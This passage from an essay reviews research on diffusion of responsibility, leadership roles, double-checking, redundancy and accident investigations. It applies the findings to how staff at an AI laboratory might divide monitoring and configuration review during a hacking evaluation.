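In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988) designated people as leaders or subordinates for a structured group task. During the task, someone appeared to have a choking fit, an emergency unrelated to either role. Subordinates generally failed to help, but leaders were quite likely to, even though helping meant breaking the experimenters' instructions and giving up their position as leader. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that leadership acts as a general cue of responsibility that extends beyond the leader's assigned task.

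If the engineer is the recognised leader of the evaluation, she may therefore feel bound to act on problems that no one listed in advance. But the experiment gives no reason to think that naming a leader makes the other three more likely to act. The subordinates behaved much like the bystanders in earlier studies.

A small undergraduate study at Berkeley suggests that feeling like a leader may matter even without a group to lead. Nichiporuk (2013), in *Power and Pro-Social Behavior*, told participants that a questionnaire had identified them as either a leader or a follower, and that the leader would decide how to split ten dollars with another viewer. Each participant then watched a screen showing what appeared to be someone choking in another room. When participants believed the other viewer was watching the same scene, 9 of 13 leaders and 3 of 12 followers got up to help. When they believed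 they were the only one watching, 10 of 13 leaders and 5 of 13 followers did. With groups this small, one or two people could change the pattern. But most of the gap between leaders and followers was present even when participants believed nobody else was watching, which fits Austin's results better than it fits the idea that a role only cancels the effect of having others present.

### Resuscitation teams

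A resuscitation team is more like the four people in the laboratory than sunbathers are. Its members are trained and work under time pressure, and they may not have worked together before. Researchers can study such teams by having them treat a manikin. They usually measure hands-on time, the time during which somebody is compressing the chest.

*Human factors in resuscitation* (Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulation in which 16 teams of three health workers faced a cardiac arrest. All the teams knew enough to treat it, but only six met the researchers' standard for how quickly they gave shocks and compressions. The successful teams showed more leadership and divided tasks more explicitly. Leadership may have made them faster, or capable people may be better at both leading and giving treatment quickly.

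The researchers ran a randomised trial with 237 medical students in teams of three. After a first simulation, some students had a technical lesson on how to hold their arms and shoulders. Others had ten minutes of instruction on leadership: decide what to do, tell your colleagues what to do, speak briefly and clearly, and make sure the team follows the algorithm. Four months later, teams that had the leadership lesson kept up chest compressions for a median of 120 of the first 180 seconds, compared with 87 for the others. They also started sooner, after 44 seconds instead of 67. The technical lesson improved technique, with 59 per cent of those teams holding their arms and shoulders correctly, compared with 23 per cent of the leadership teams.

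Simply naming a leader seems to achieve much less. Hunziker, O'Connell and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of designated leadership and team-size on cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, randomly assigned 90 teams of students to have a designated leader or to sort out leadership themselves. Hands-on time averaged 103 seconds with a designated leader and 106 without, a difference well within chance. The teams without one gave the first shock sooner, but their arm and shoulder positions were worse. The same trial compared teams of three with teams of six, and hands-on time was again 103 and 106 seconds. This result supports neither the view that adding people helps nor the view that it hurts.

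One might object that students don't know how to lead. But Rifai, Sellmann and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-On Times, Adherence to Recommendations and Variance in Execution*, had a similar result with 286 teams of doctors, mostly in their second or third year of clinical training. In some teams a tutor picked a leader at random just before the simulation began. This imitated hospitals where the first person to reach an emergency puts on a garment that marks them as leader. Having a designated leader made no difference to hands-on time, to the number of compressions or to whether the team gave a shock each time it should have. (The paper's discussion credits designated leaders with making performance more consistent, but its own results show no such effect.)

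Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from this null result. The teams were already compressing the chest 88 to 90 per cent of the time, and earlier research had found no further gain in survival above 81 per cent, so a leader had little left to improve. Every team had also received a diagram of the steps to follow, which settled the tasks and their order, so it may not have mattered much who was in charge.

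In *The impact of brief written leadership instructions on leadership behaviour*, Haude and Marsch (2020) picked a leader at random in each of 20 teams of six medical students and gave everyone brief written instructions on how to lead and how to follow. Hands-on time was 65 per cent, compared with 52 per cent in 16 earlier teams that had faced the same scenario without the instructions. This is consistent with the idea that a role needs content as well as a name. But the comparison teams came from an earlier study, so something else may have differed between the two groups.

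Even a role with a clear task and some training can fail to help. Mormando, Capogna and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of CPR coach presence and position*, tested a "CPR coach", who gives the team feedback on its compressions as it works. They randomised 42 teams of four junior doctors. In some teams, one of the four became the coach after an hour's training. In the others, everyone except the leader had ordinary duties. The coach made no significant difference to the leader's or the team's performance. Mormando and colleagues suggest that the junior teams may not have known how to use a coach. They also cite a review of seven studies in which coaching seemed to improve compressions, although the reviewers rated the evidence as weak.

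Assigning someone a role also leaves one fewer person free for other work, as it did on the coach's team. Hunziker and Tschan's review cites a study of 20 real resuscitations in which leaders who joined in the physical work tended to lead less well. Similarly, an engineer who is restarting failed tasks and answering the outside evaluator's questions may direct the other people in the room less well, even if the chart assigns her that role.

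### Joining late and handing over

The resuscitation research is most useful on how roles are accepted and handed over, which is easy to forget when drawing up a rota. Hunziker and colleagues observed 20 groups in which nurses began treating a simulated cardiac arrest and a junior doctor then joined them. In every group the nurses handed over the lead as soon as the doctor arrived, but some of the doctors were slow to take it, so a team could have no leader for a while even though a competent nurse had just been leading it. Teams did better when the doctor took the lead within the first 30 seconds, but the doctor's leadership later on made no such difference.

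Hand-overs also introduce errors. In another simulation, the researchers checked 201 pieces of information that teams passed to people who joined partway through, and 18 per cent were inaccurate. Quantities that changed over time, such as the number of shocks or doses so far, were the most likely to be wrong. People made fewer mistakes if they had already put the information in the form they would need later, for instance by saying aloud "this is the third defibrillation at 300 joules". The security engineer could likewise say "that's the second request from sandbox 41" when it happens, instead of reconstructing the count when the safety researcher takes over.

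Teams also do better when they start together. In a randomised trial, some teams had all three doctors present when the heart stopped, while others began with one doctor and the other two came when called. The teams that had to assemble during the emergency compressed the chest for less time, gave the first shock later and issued fewer commands. *Hands-on time during cardiopulmonary resuscitation is affected by the process of teambuilding* reports that in pilot experiments, about five minutes together beforehand was enough for a team to organise itself. A laboratory could easily set aside that time at the start of the day, and the findings suggest taking care when someone, such as a security engineer, joins the team late at night.

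### The surgical checklist

Surgeons have tried something like role definition on a far larger scale, but mixed with so many other measures that the results are hard to interpret. Under the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, the operating team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At the second pause, everyone introduces themselves by name and role. The team also confirms the patient's identity and where to cut, checks whether the patient has had antibiotics and, at the end, counts the instruments and sponges.

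Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths and complications fell substantially after hospitals in eight cities around the world introduced the surgical safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) made a similar before-and-after comparison across hospitals in Ontario and found no significant reduction in either.

The two results may be compatible. The hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied had agreed to join a research project that included training and data collection, and some were in poor countries where there was more to improve. Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist when the province began to require public reports on its use. Nearly all of them reported using it nearly all the time, but a nurse can complete the form without the surgeon taking part. The first study may also have overstated the benefit. Neither study had a control group, so factors other than the checklist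 could explain either result.

Even the favourable result is weak evidence about roles. If fewer patients died because more of them got antibiotics on time, the introductions may have contributed nothing. An introduction is also only a small part of a role. When the security engineer tells the outside evaluator his name and job title, she learns whom to ask about networks, but neither of them learns who will act on an unlisted request. The Ontario result is more useful as a warning about compliance. A laboratory that required a signed role sheet for every evaluation could collect every signature without changing how anyone behaves.

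### "Not my job"

Defining roles could also backfire, because making a problem one person's job gives everyone else an excuse to ignore it. Suppose the safety researcher knows that the security engineer has the log, the list and the authority to pause a sandbox. She sees the odd address on his screen and says nothing, because the log is his job. Without the assignment, she might have asked about it.

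*Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency* provides some evidence for this worry. In its experiment with 179 undergraduates, women were slower to help when other bystanders were present, and slower still when one of them was medically competent. Men were not significantly slower when others were present. The result seems to conflict with the seizure study, where everyone in a considerably smaller group went for help although they thought a premedical student was listening. The competent bystander had no assigned role, but if competence alone makes others hold back, an explicit assignment might well do so too.

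The same experiment suggests a way round the problem. When a medically competent bystander was present, women gave less direct help but reported the emergency more. It is sensible to leave treatment to an expert while still raising the alarm, and a laboratory could explicitly ask its staff to divide the work this way. The security engineer would have the specific duty of checking outgoing requests and pausing sandboxes, while everyone in the room would have a general duty to tell him about anything that looks odd, even if he has probably seen it.

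Similarly, in the resuscitation simulations, Hunziker and colleagues found that senior doctors, who arrived last, helped most when, instead of taking over, they asked good questions that drew the junior doctor's attention to possible problems. The junior doctor kept the role, and the team still benefited from the senior doctor's knowledge.

People tend to leave shared duties to each other, so the general duty to report won't work perfectly, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the security engineer catches 80 per cent of dangerous requests, and each of the other three has only a 30 per cent chance of noticing one and mentioning it. If their misses are independent, the chance that all four let a dangerous request pass falls from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent (0.2 × 0.7³). The 7 per cent figure also depends on the engineer reading the log just as carefully when he knows three other people may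 catch what he misses. Most of what they mention will be harmless, since a hacking evaluation is full of things that look odd, but he has the list and can usually answer in a few seconds.

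## When a second checker catches more errors and when not

The calculated drop in missed dangerous requests, from 20 per cent to about 7, depends heavily on the assumption that the four people's misses were independent. A case with only two people shows how much this assumption matters.

Suppose the laboratory has someone review the configuration of every evaluation before it starts. The configuration is the set of files that determines which model runs, which tasks it attempts, which addresses its sandboxes can reach and which safeguards are off. A reviewer working alone misses a serious mistake in these files with probability *m*. The laboratory then adds a second reviewer. Each now knows that the other will look too, so both read a little less carefully, and each misses the mistake with probability *n*. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *n* × *n*, and the pair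 does better than the lone reviewer when

*n*² < *m*, or equivalently *n* < √*m*.

If a careful reviewer working alone misses 10 per cent of mistakes, two reviewers could each miss about 32 per cent (the square root of 0.10 is about 0.32) and together still do about as well. That is roughly a threefold increase in each person's miss rate. For a reviewer who misses only 1 per cent alone, the rate could rise tenfold, to 10 per cent.

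Social loafing as large as Latané and colleagues measured for pairs wouldn't cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If it lowered each reviewer's detection rate in proportion, from 90 to 74 per cent, and the reviewers missed mistakes independently, the two would together miss about 7 per cent of mistakes, compared with 10 per cent for one reviewer working alone.

The formula also holds only if one objection is enough to stop the launch. If the head of evaluations postpones a run only when both reviewers object, a mistake gets through whenever either of them misses it. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of mistakes, 19 per cent get through (1 − 0.9²), nearly twice as many as with one reviewer, even though neither has become less careful.

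### When one miss makes the next more likely

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out to estimate how often human error would disable a nuclear plant's safety systems. In one example, Person A does a task and Person B checks it. If the two are equally error-prone and fully independent, the chance that A errs and B misses the error is the square of one person's chance of erring. Swain and Guttmann call this situation "most unusual". They also think it unlikely that a checker would never catch A's errors. Most real pairs fall between these two extremes.

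Dependence is the degree to which one person's miss makes another's miss more likely. Swain and Guttmann define five levels of it, each with an equation for the chance that the second person fails if the first has. The table shows the results for two reviewers who would each miss 10 per cent of mistakes if they worked separately. The last column gives the break-even point, which is the highest individual miss rate at which the pair still matches a lone reviewer who misses 10 per cent.

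| Dependence | Chance that the second misses, given that the first did | With *n* = 0.10 | Both miss | Break-even *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *n* | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.32 |
| Low | (1 + 19*n*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.015 | 0.30 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*n*)/7 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.27 |
| High | (1 + *n*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.17 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

The equation for high dependence works like a coin toss. After the first reviewer misses an error, half the time the second is certain to miss it too, and the other half he is as likely to catch it as if he were working alone. With moderate dependence he is certain to miss it one time in seven, and with low dependence one time in twenty.

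High dependence leaves at least half of the first reviewer's misses in place, however good the second reviewer is. If the laboratory trains the second reviewer until he misses only 1 per cent on his own, the joint rate falls from 5.5 per cent to just over 5 per cent. If it instead makes the two reviews independent and leaves his skill unchanged, the joint rate falls much further, to 1 per cent.

Dependence also means that less loafing is enough to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. At high dependence, a pair does no better than a lone reviewer who misses 10 per cent of errors once each member misses 17 per cent, compared with 32 per cent when their misses are independent. If each reviewer's miss rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the pair misses 4 per cent of errors when their misses are independent. At high dependence it misses 12 per cent (0.20 × 0.60), which is worse than the lone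 reviewer. Neither the loafing nor the dependence would have made the pair worse than one person by itself.

These levels are convenient points on a continuum, and the equations are based more on judgment than on measurement. Swain and Guttmann prefer real data on how often the second person fails after the first one has, and recommend the model only where such data aren't available. Choosing a level also takes judgment. They rate dependence higher when two actions are close together in time and space, when they belong to the same function, and when the people are alike in status, training and responsibility. They advise an analyst who can't decide between two levels to take the higher one.

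Dependence can also be negative, meaning that one person's failure makes the other's less likely. Swain and Guttmann mention rivalry between workers as a cause, but they leave negative dependence out of their model because people in nuclear plants mostly cooperate. It might occur with an outside evaluator whose reputation rests on finding what the laboratory overlooked. By contrast, two engineers from the same team who read the same file on the same afternoon have almost every feature the guidelines associate with high dependence.

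### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug, dose and rate without knowing what the first nurse found. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "that's five milligrams, isn't it?" and the second looks at the syringe and agrees. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, recommends independent checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* (2019), because a primed checker tends to see what she expects to see. Priming raises what the nuclear handbook calls dependence.

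Armitage (2008), in *Double checking medicines*, reviewed 991 reports of drug errors and interviewed 40 health professionals at a hospital in northern England, 34 of whom talked about double-checking at length. They thought the process inconsistent, and four themes recurred: deference to authority, reduction of responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time. The last two would make a nurse miss more errors even if she were the only checker. Reduced responsibility is the slackening that the break-even formula allows for. Deference is more damaging, because a junior nurse who trusts a senior colleague's arithmetic will be wrong on exactly the doses the colleague got wrong.

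The error reports in Armitage's material showed that mistakes had got past double checks, and the hospital did not appear to respond by investigating the checking itself. Because error reports are written when something goes wrong, they can't show how many mistakes the second nurse caught. They are therefore evidence of how double checks fail, but not of how often they fail.

Comparisons of error rates have shown modest benefits from a second checker. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a 29 per cent fall whose practical importance the study's authors doubted. If the first nurse was equally careful under both arrangements, the second missed about 71 per cent of the first nurse's errors, which is worse than the 55 per cent in the table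 for high dependence. But the first nurse may have been less careful because someone would check her work, in which case the second caught more than 29 per cent of her errors. The two error rates are consistent with both explanations.

Reviewers of the wider literature have mostly criticized its quality. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, found that most studies simply asked nurses whether they thought double-checking would reduce errors. Three quantitative studies showed a modest decrease, but the reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to support or refute the practice. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, also found the evidence insufficient after reviewing 13 studies, three of which they rated as good. Of these three, one linked double-checking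 to significantly fewer errors, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so most of this research can't show whether independence matters.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, recorded that difference directly. Observers in a children's hospital followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and noted the kind of check used. A reviewer who didn't know the kind of check then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors.

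Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check on 36 of them (1.0 per cent), a primed check on 92.5 per cent, and an incomplete check or none on the remaining 6.5 per cent. An auditor counting signatures would have concluded that the hospital nearly always followed its policy. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of what makes nurses follow such policies, similarly warns that a documented check may not have been independent.

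Where the policy applied, double-checked doses were not significantly less likely to contain an error. The odds of an error were 0.89 times those for other doses (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), and Westbrook and colleagues concluded that primed checks conferred no benefit over single checks. Some doubt remains because the interval includes both a reduction of about a third and an increase of about a fifth. It is wide partly because nurses skipped or cut short only 231 of the required checks. The study also had far too few independent checks to show whether those work better.

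Checks that nurses chose to make did seem to help. For the 1,577 doses that did not require a second nurse, nurses called one in about a quarter of cases, and the odds of an error were then 29 per cent lower. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a specific doubt, so her colleague looks for a specific problem. Nurses who ask may also simply be more careful. Using a second person took 6.4 minutes per check, or 107 hours for every thousand doses checked.

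Simulations show in more detail how a double check fails. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* tracked 29 mistakes in ordering or preparing a drug that staff could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't recognise that it was wrong, so asking them to check more steps would not have helped.

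### What weak evidence can support

ISMP replied to Koyama and colleagues' review within weeks. It agreed that good studies were scarce, but objected to concluding from this that double-checking is useless. Ten of the 13 studies were of poor or fair quality. Several had few participants or few errors, and several relied on staff to report their own mistakes, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. More than half looked at double checks on all kinds of medicines, while ISMP recommends them only for a few especially dangerous drugs and tasks. This is a fair objection to reading "insufficient evidence" as "no effect", which some people do. For example, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a later review, reports that Koyama and colleagues had shown double-checking to be "not an effective intervention".

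ISMP also made the stronger claim that all seven studies that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double-checking. If checking did nothing and each study were equally likely to lean either way, all seven would favour it less than 1 per cent of the time (0.5⁷). But this calculation has the same weakness as the one for two reviewers, because studies that share a flaw, such as relying on reported errors, can all be wrong together. Journals may also be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Among the good studies, ISMP counts two that favoured double-checking, while Koyama and colleagues count only one significant association.

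The best single piece of evidence for ISMP's position is a 2018 randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues. Two nurses detected a wrong vial more often than one nurse did, and also did better, though by less, on a dose that had to be calculated from the patient's weight. ISMP describes the double check in this trial as independent, but sometimes an inexperienced nurse suspected an error and a more experienced colleague talked her out of acting on it. She might have acted if she had been working alone. The formula *n* × *n* leaves this out because it counts a mistake as caught once either person notices it.

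ISMP's advice to use fewer and better checks is sensible, given how long checks take, but the evidence for being selective isn't strong either. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. The units reported their own errors and the analysis didn't adjust for other differences between them, so the units that checked selectively may have been more candid or have treated sicker babies. Units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug, which makes it hard to believe that the checking explains the pattern.

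### Why more guards might mean less security

The medication studies examine whether a second checker helps enough to justify the extra work. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, asked whether extra people could do harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the facilities less secure.

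Extra guards are supposed to work like spare parts in a machine, with one taking over if another fails. Sagan doubted the three assumptions behind this reasoning: that adding a guard creates no new ways for the whole force to fail, that the existing guards stay as alert as before, and that the people running the facility don't take more risks because they feel better protected.

**Common-cause failure.** Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces a passage in which Sagan illustrates the first problem with an aircraft. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures disable all the engines. If each engine has a small chance *q* of failing on a flight, and the plane can fly on any one engine, a one-engine plane crashes with probability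 *q*. With two engines the risk falls to about 0.8*q*, nearly all of it from the chance that one engine catches fire and destroys the other. With three engines the risk rises to about 1.2*q*, which is higher than with one.

An extra guard can make a site less safe by turning out to be an insider who helps the attackers, just as an extra engine can make a plane less safe by catching fire. For checkers, the term "common cause" can cover two different problems. In the first, two reviewers overlook a mistake because both trust the same misleading comment in the file, so the second reviewer adds little but does no harm. In the second, the extra reviewer makes things worse, as the burning engine does. This can happen only if he can also damage the work, for example by editing the configuration or by persuading his colleague that a real problem is harmless.

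Sagan's second problem is shirking, or diffusion of responsibility. He thinks engineers overlook it because a spare part, unlike a guard, can't relax when another is added. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, supports Sagan with the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of finding the fault. The example doesn't really support that. If 100 people each had even an independent 5 per cent chance of catching the fault, all of them would miss it only 0.6 per cent of the time. Either almost nobody looked, or the reviewers shared a blind spot that a smaller group would also have had.

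The third problem is **overcompensation**, where people who feel safer take more risks. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 when hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. The joint had two rubber seals, and NASA treated the second as a backup. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their support for a postponement after a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold had stiffened both seals, and both failed. Others blame pressure to launch, or a culture in which engineers had come to accept warning signs as normal, and Sagan's explanation doesn't exclude these. But the managers' own accounts show that they relied on the second seal when they decided to go ahead.

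Even if Sagan is right about each problem, he has shown only that adding guards *can* backfire. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, makes this point in his reply and notes that Sagan never recommends against hiring more. Bunn adds that a facility that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its guards, screen recruits less thoroughly or hold down pay. But he also gives reasons why guards might become individually more effective in a larger force. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stand and fight if there were more of them. A larger force can also have enough people to require that nobody performs a critical task alone, which protects against insiders.

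Bunn's most useful objection is to how Sagan's model calculates the effect of shirking. The model starts with one guard who is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each additional guard *multiplies* everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or perhaps by 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption, if the guards act independently.

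| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The first and third models imply opposite choices for a manager deciding between four guards and six. Bunn points out that there was no public data on which model, if any, is right, and that the answer probably differs between facilities. He proposes measuring it in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already run. Someone other than the guards would design the exercise, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. All the models, even on Sagan's assumptions, imply that going from one guard to two helps.

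*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three problems in a computer simulation of a facility that hires guards whenever security seems too low. Only infiltration made hiring backfire by itself. As the guard force outgrew management's ability to supervise it, more infiltrators got in, security fell, and the facility hired more guards. Shirking alone wasted money without lowering security in the long run, but it made infiltration worse because the facility hired more guards to make up for less effective ones. Overcompensation didn't make hiring backfire by itself either, but it gave the facility more to protect and brought it closer to the point where hiring would backfire.

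The simulation tests Sagan's logic without data from real guards, and its result on shirking partly follows from how the model defines shirking. In the earlier conference version, each guard's effectiveness never drops below 55 per cent, however many guards there are, so hiring enough of them always makes up for the shirking. Under the model's equations, ten guards have the strength of ten fully effective ones, but 12 have the strength of only about eight, and the facility needs about 17 to regain its original strength. If effectiveness could fall to zero, as in Sagan's model, hiring would not make up for the loss. The more robust finding is probably that shirking matters most in combination with another problem, as it did for the two reviewers who slackened while their misses were highly dependent.

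### Two reviewers, one configuration

Suppose the configuration for tonight's hacking evaluation at the laboratory contains a mistake. A network rule should let the sandboxes reach only the server that supplies software packages, but it lets them reach any address on the internet. The engineer reviews the files, approves them and messages the security engineer, "Only the package server is open, can you confirm?" He opens the same file, sees a comment above the rule that mentions the package server, and approves. The configuration now has two signatures, but the message primed the second check, and the security engineer was probably much less likely to find the mistake than if he had reviewed the files alone.

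The same two people could do an independent check in about the same time. The engineer reads the files. The security engineer, without seeing her verdict or the comment, starts a sandbox with no model in it, tries to connect to a few addresses that should be blocked, and writes down which ones respond. Then they compare results. A misleading comment can't fool him, and she won't be misled if a test connection fails for an unrelated reason. If either of them finds a problem, they hold the run until they have explained it, even if the more senior one is sure it's nothing.

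Suppose 100 serious mistakes reach review over a few years, and each person alone would miss 10. The primed arrangement might let through five or six if it amounts to high dependence, and 12 if both reviewers also become less careful and miss 20 per cent each. The independent arrangement would let through one, or four if both became less careful to the same degree. Both arrangements are idealised. The engineer and the security engineer may, for instance, both take the list of permitted addresses from the same planning document. If somebody put an unsafe address on that list, the files and the test connections will both match it, and both reviewers will approve it. To catch the mistake, one of them would have to ask why the tasks need each address. ISMP similarly asks nurses to consider whether the drug suits the patient at all, as well as whether the syringe matches the prescription.

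A laboratory could measure how dependent its reviewers are by planting mistakes in 200 configurations that no real run will use, mixing them with sound ones and having two people review them all. If each person misses 20 of the planted mistakes, they should miss about two of the same ones under independence and about 11 under high dependence. The test would share a limitation that Bunn notes for mock attacks on nuclear plants, where the guards know that they are being tested. Reviewers who know that someone has planted mistakes will read more carefully than usual, so the results could underestimate how much each relies on the other. The test would still reveal mistakes that neither person can spot even when trying, and a third reviewer with the same training would probably miss those too.

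## Accidents and rescues with extra people at the controls

The people in an accident report didn't know that anyone would study them, unlike guards in a mock attack or reviewers looking for planted mistakes. Investigators often have recordings and sworn testimony, and can sometimes establish who stood where and who said what to within a few seconds. In the six cases below, somebody joined a procedure that could have run without them, or a team divided a job among more people than usual. In four cases, the additional people failed to prevent the harm or helped cause it. In the other two, extra pilots helped land a crippled airliner.

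A case supports diffusion of responsibility if the presence of others led someone who could have acted to leave it to them. Deference looks much the same from outside, but a junior officer who trusts his captain's judgment over his own would defer even if the two were alone. People may also stay silent simply because a guest is blocking the screen.

### Guests on a submarine

On 9 February 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* took 16 civilians out from Pearl Harbor for the day, as part of a Navy publicity programme. The captain showed them steep dives and fast turns, and then an emergency surfacing, in which compressed air forces the water out of the ballast tanks and the submarine shoots upwards. The submarine came up under the *Ehime Maru*, a Japanese training ship for high-school students, and nine people on the ship died.

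A submerged crew finds other ships mainly by listening. Sonar gives a ship's direction but not its distance. To work out the distance, the submarine has to hold a steady course for a few minutes, turn, and hold another, while a technician at the fire control station watches how the ship's direction changes. The control room's sonar display was broken that day. The officer of the deck, who directs the submarine's movements, was supposed to keep visiting the sonar room next door instead, but he never went back after the start of his watch.

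The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, counted 33 people in the two rooms when the manoeuvres began. According to the NTSB's *Marine Accident Brief* (2005), six or eight guests stood around the fire control station and blocked the technician from reaching a paper plot of nearby ships. He stopped updating it and told nobody. Nobody mentioned it, so he assumed nobody had noticed. Other guests stood in front of two screens that the officer of the deck relied on. Lunch with the guests had overrun, and the captain later wrote that he had hurried to get them back on time, although he had denied this to investigators. He allowed five minutes to prepare for the rise to periscope depth, although his own standing orders required at least eight.

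The NTSB concluded that the guests had not directly caused the collision, but it listed the crew's failure to manage them as a contributing factor. It also found that the abandoned plot made no difference, because neither the captain nor the officer of the deck tried to look at it. The rushed courses mattered far more. The NTSB calculated that if the submarine had held its last two courses for the required three minutes each, the direction to the *Ehime Maru* would have changed by about 50 degrees instead of 10, which would have shown the crew that it was close.

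Crowding also doesn't explain why several people kept relevant information to themselves. Before a submarine rises, the officer of the deck briefs the key members of the watch about nearby ships. This officer skipped the briefing, which he said he would never normally do. He blamed the time limit, but added that "I had the commanding officer present, the executive officer present", along with other department heads and a visiting chief of staff. That is probably about as close to an admission of diffusion as an accident investigation will produce. But he also described deference, saying that the captain had more experience and could judge the situation faster.

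Deference fits the fire control technician's case better than diffusion of responsibility does. Shortly before the submarine reached periscope depth, his system put the *Ehime Maru* at 4,000 yards, close enough that he had to report it, but he missed the figure in the rush. The captain had already announced that he had "a good feel" for the contacts, and he then looked through the periscope and saw no ship. The technician told investigators that he had therefore moved the *Ehime Maru* back to 9,000 yards on his display, though recorded data show that he made the change after the collision. All the crew members interviewed said they had never doubted the captain's assessment. If so, they didn't know of a danger that they could have left to somebody else. The NTSB also suggests that the guests' presence made the crew more reluctant to interrupt the captain, perhaps for fear of embarrassment.

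The captain had also changed his own role without announcing it. During the manoeuvres he stood behind the officer of the deck and dictated each course and depth, and the officer repeated his words to the crew. The technician called the officer "a mouthpiece". The Navy had two officers in these positions so that the captain could check the officer's decisions, but nobody was checking them once the captain made them himself.

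The most senior person aboard was the chief of staff of the Pacific submarine force, who was escorting the guests. An escort answered the guests' questions and typically had no part in running the submarine safely. Nathman, Sullivan and colleagues (2001), in *Court of Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Collision Between USS Greeneville*, nevertheless called him remiss in his duties. He was both a superior and an observer, like a head of research who drops in on an evaluation. The briefing seemed unnecessary to the officer of the deck partly because of the people present, including the chief of staff.

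One extra person did what advocates of more observers hope for. An off-duty sonar technician came back for his jacket, and the supervisor asked him to stand beside a trainee. He told the trainee to keep watching the display and asked the guests to leave the sonar room. He also noticed a pattern on the screen that suggested a ship was close, and raised it with the supervisor, the fire control technician and the executive officer. The submarine's own speed turned out to have caused the pattern. Nobody had briefed him on the ships that sonar was tracking, and he referred to the ship he thought was close by the number of one that sonar had lost half an hour earlier. A two-minute briefing might have made his question harder to dismiss, but it might equally have led him to drop it sooner.

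The Navy's later rules give each group of four to eight guests an escort with no other duties. The Navy also recommends taking guests to the mess before the crew prepares to rise to periscope depth. Similarly, a laboratory could, for instance, give people who come to watch an evaluation a copy of the log on a separate screen and assign one employee to answer their questions.

### Who has the throttles?

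Extra crew joined the bridge of the destroyer *John S. McCain* as it approached Singapore before dawn on 21 August 2017. The captain had been there since 1:15. Two officers arrived at 4:18 to help with navigation and with tracking other ships, and the executive officer came at 4:30 to provide more supervision. The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017) counts ten people on the bridge.

At 5:19 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while also adjusting the speed. He ordered the helmsman to keep the steering and a second sailor in the next seat, the lee helmsman, to take the throttles. According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, somebody accidentally switched the steering to the lee helmsman's seat as well. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported that he had lost steering. The transfer had also centred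 the rudder, so the ship began to swing left.

The captain ordered the ship to slow down. Its two propeller shafts were no longer linked, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left one. The right shaft kept turning at the setting for 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which pushed the ship further left, into the path of a tanker. The crew regained the steering from a backup station after about three minutes, too late to avoid a collision that killed ten sailors.

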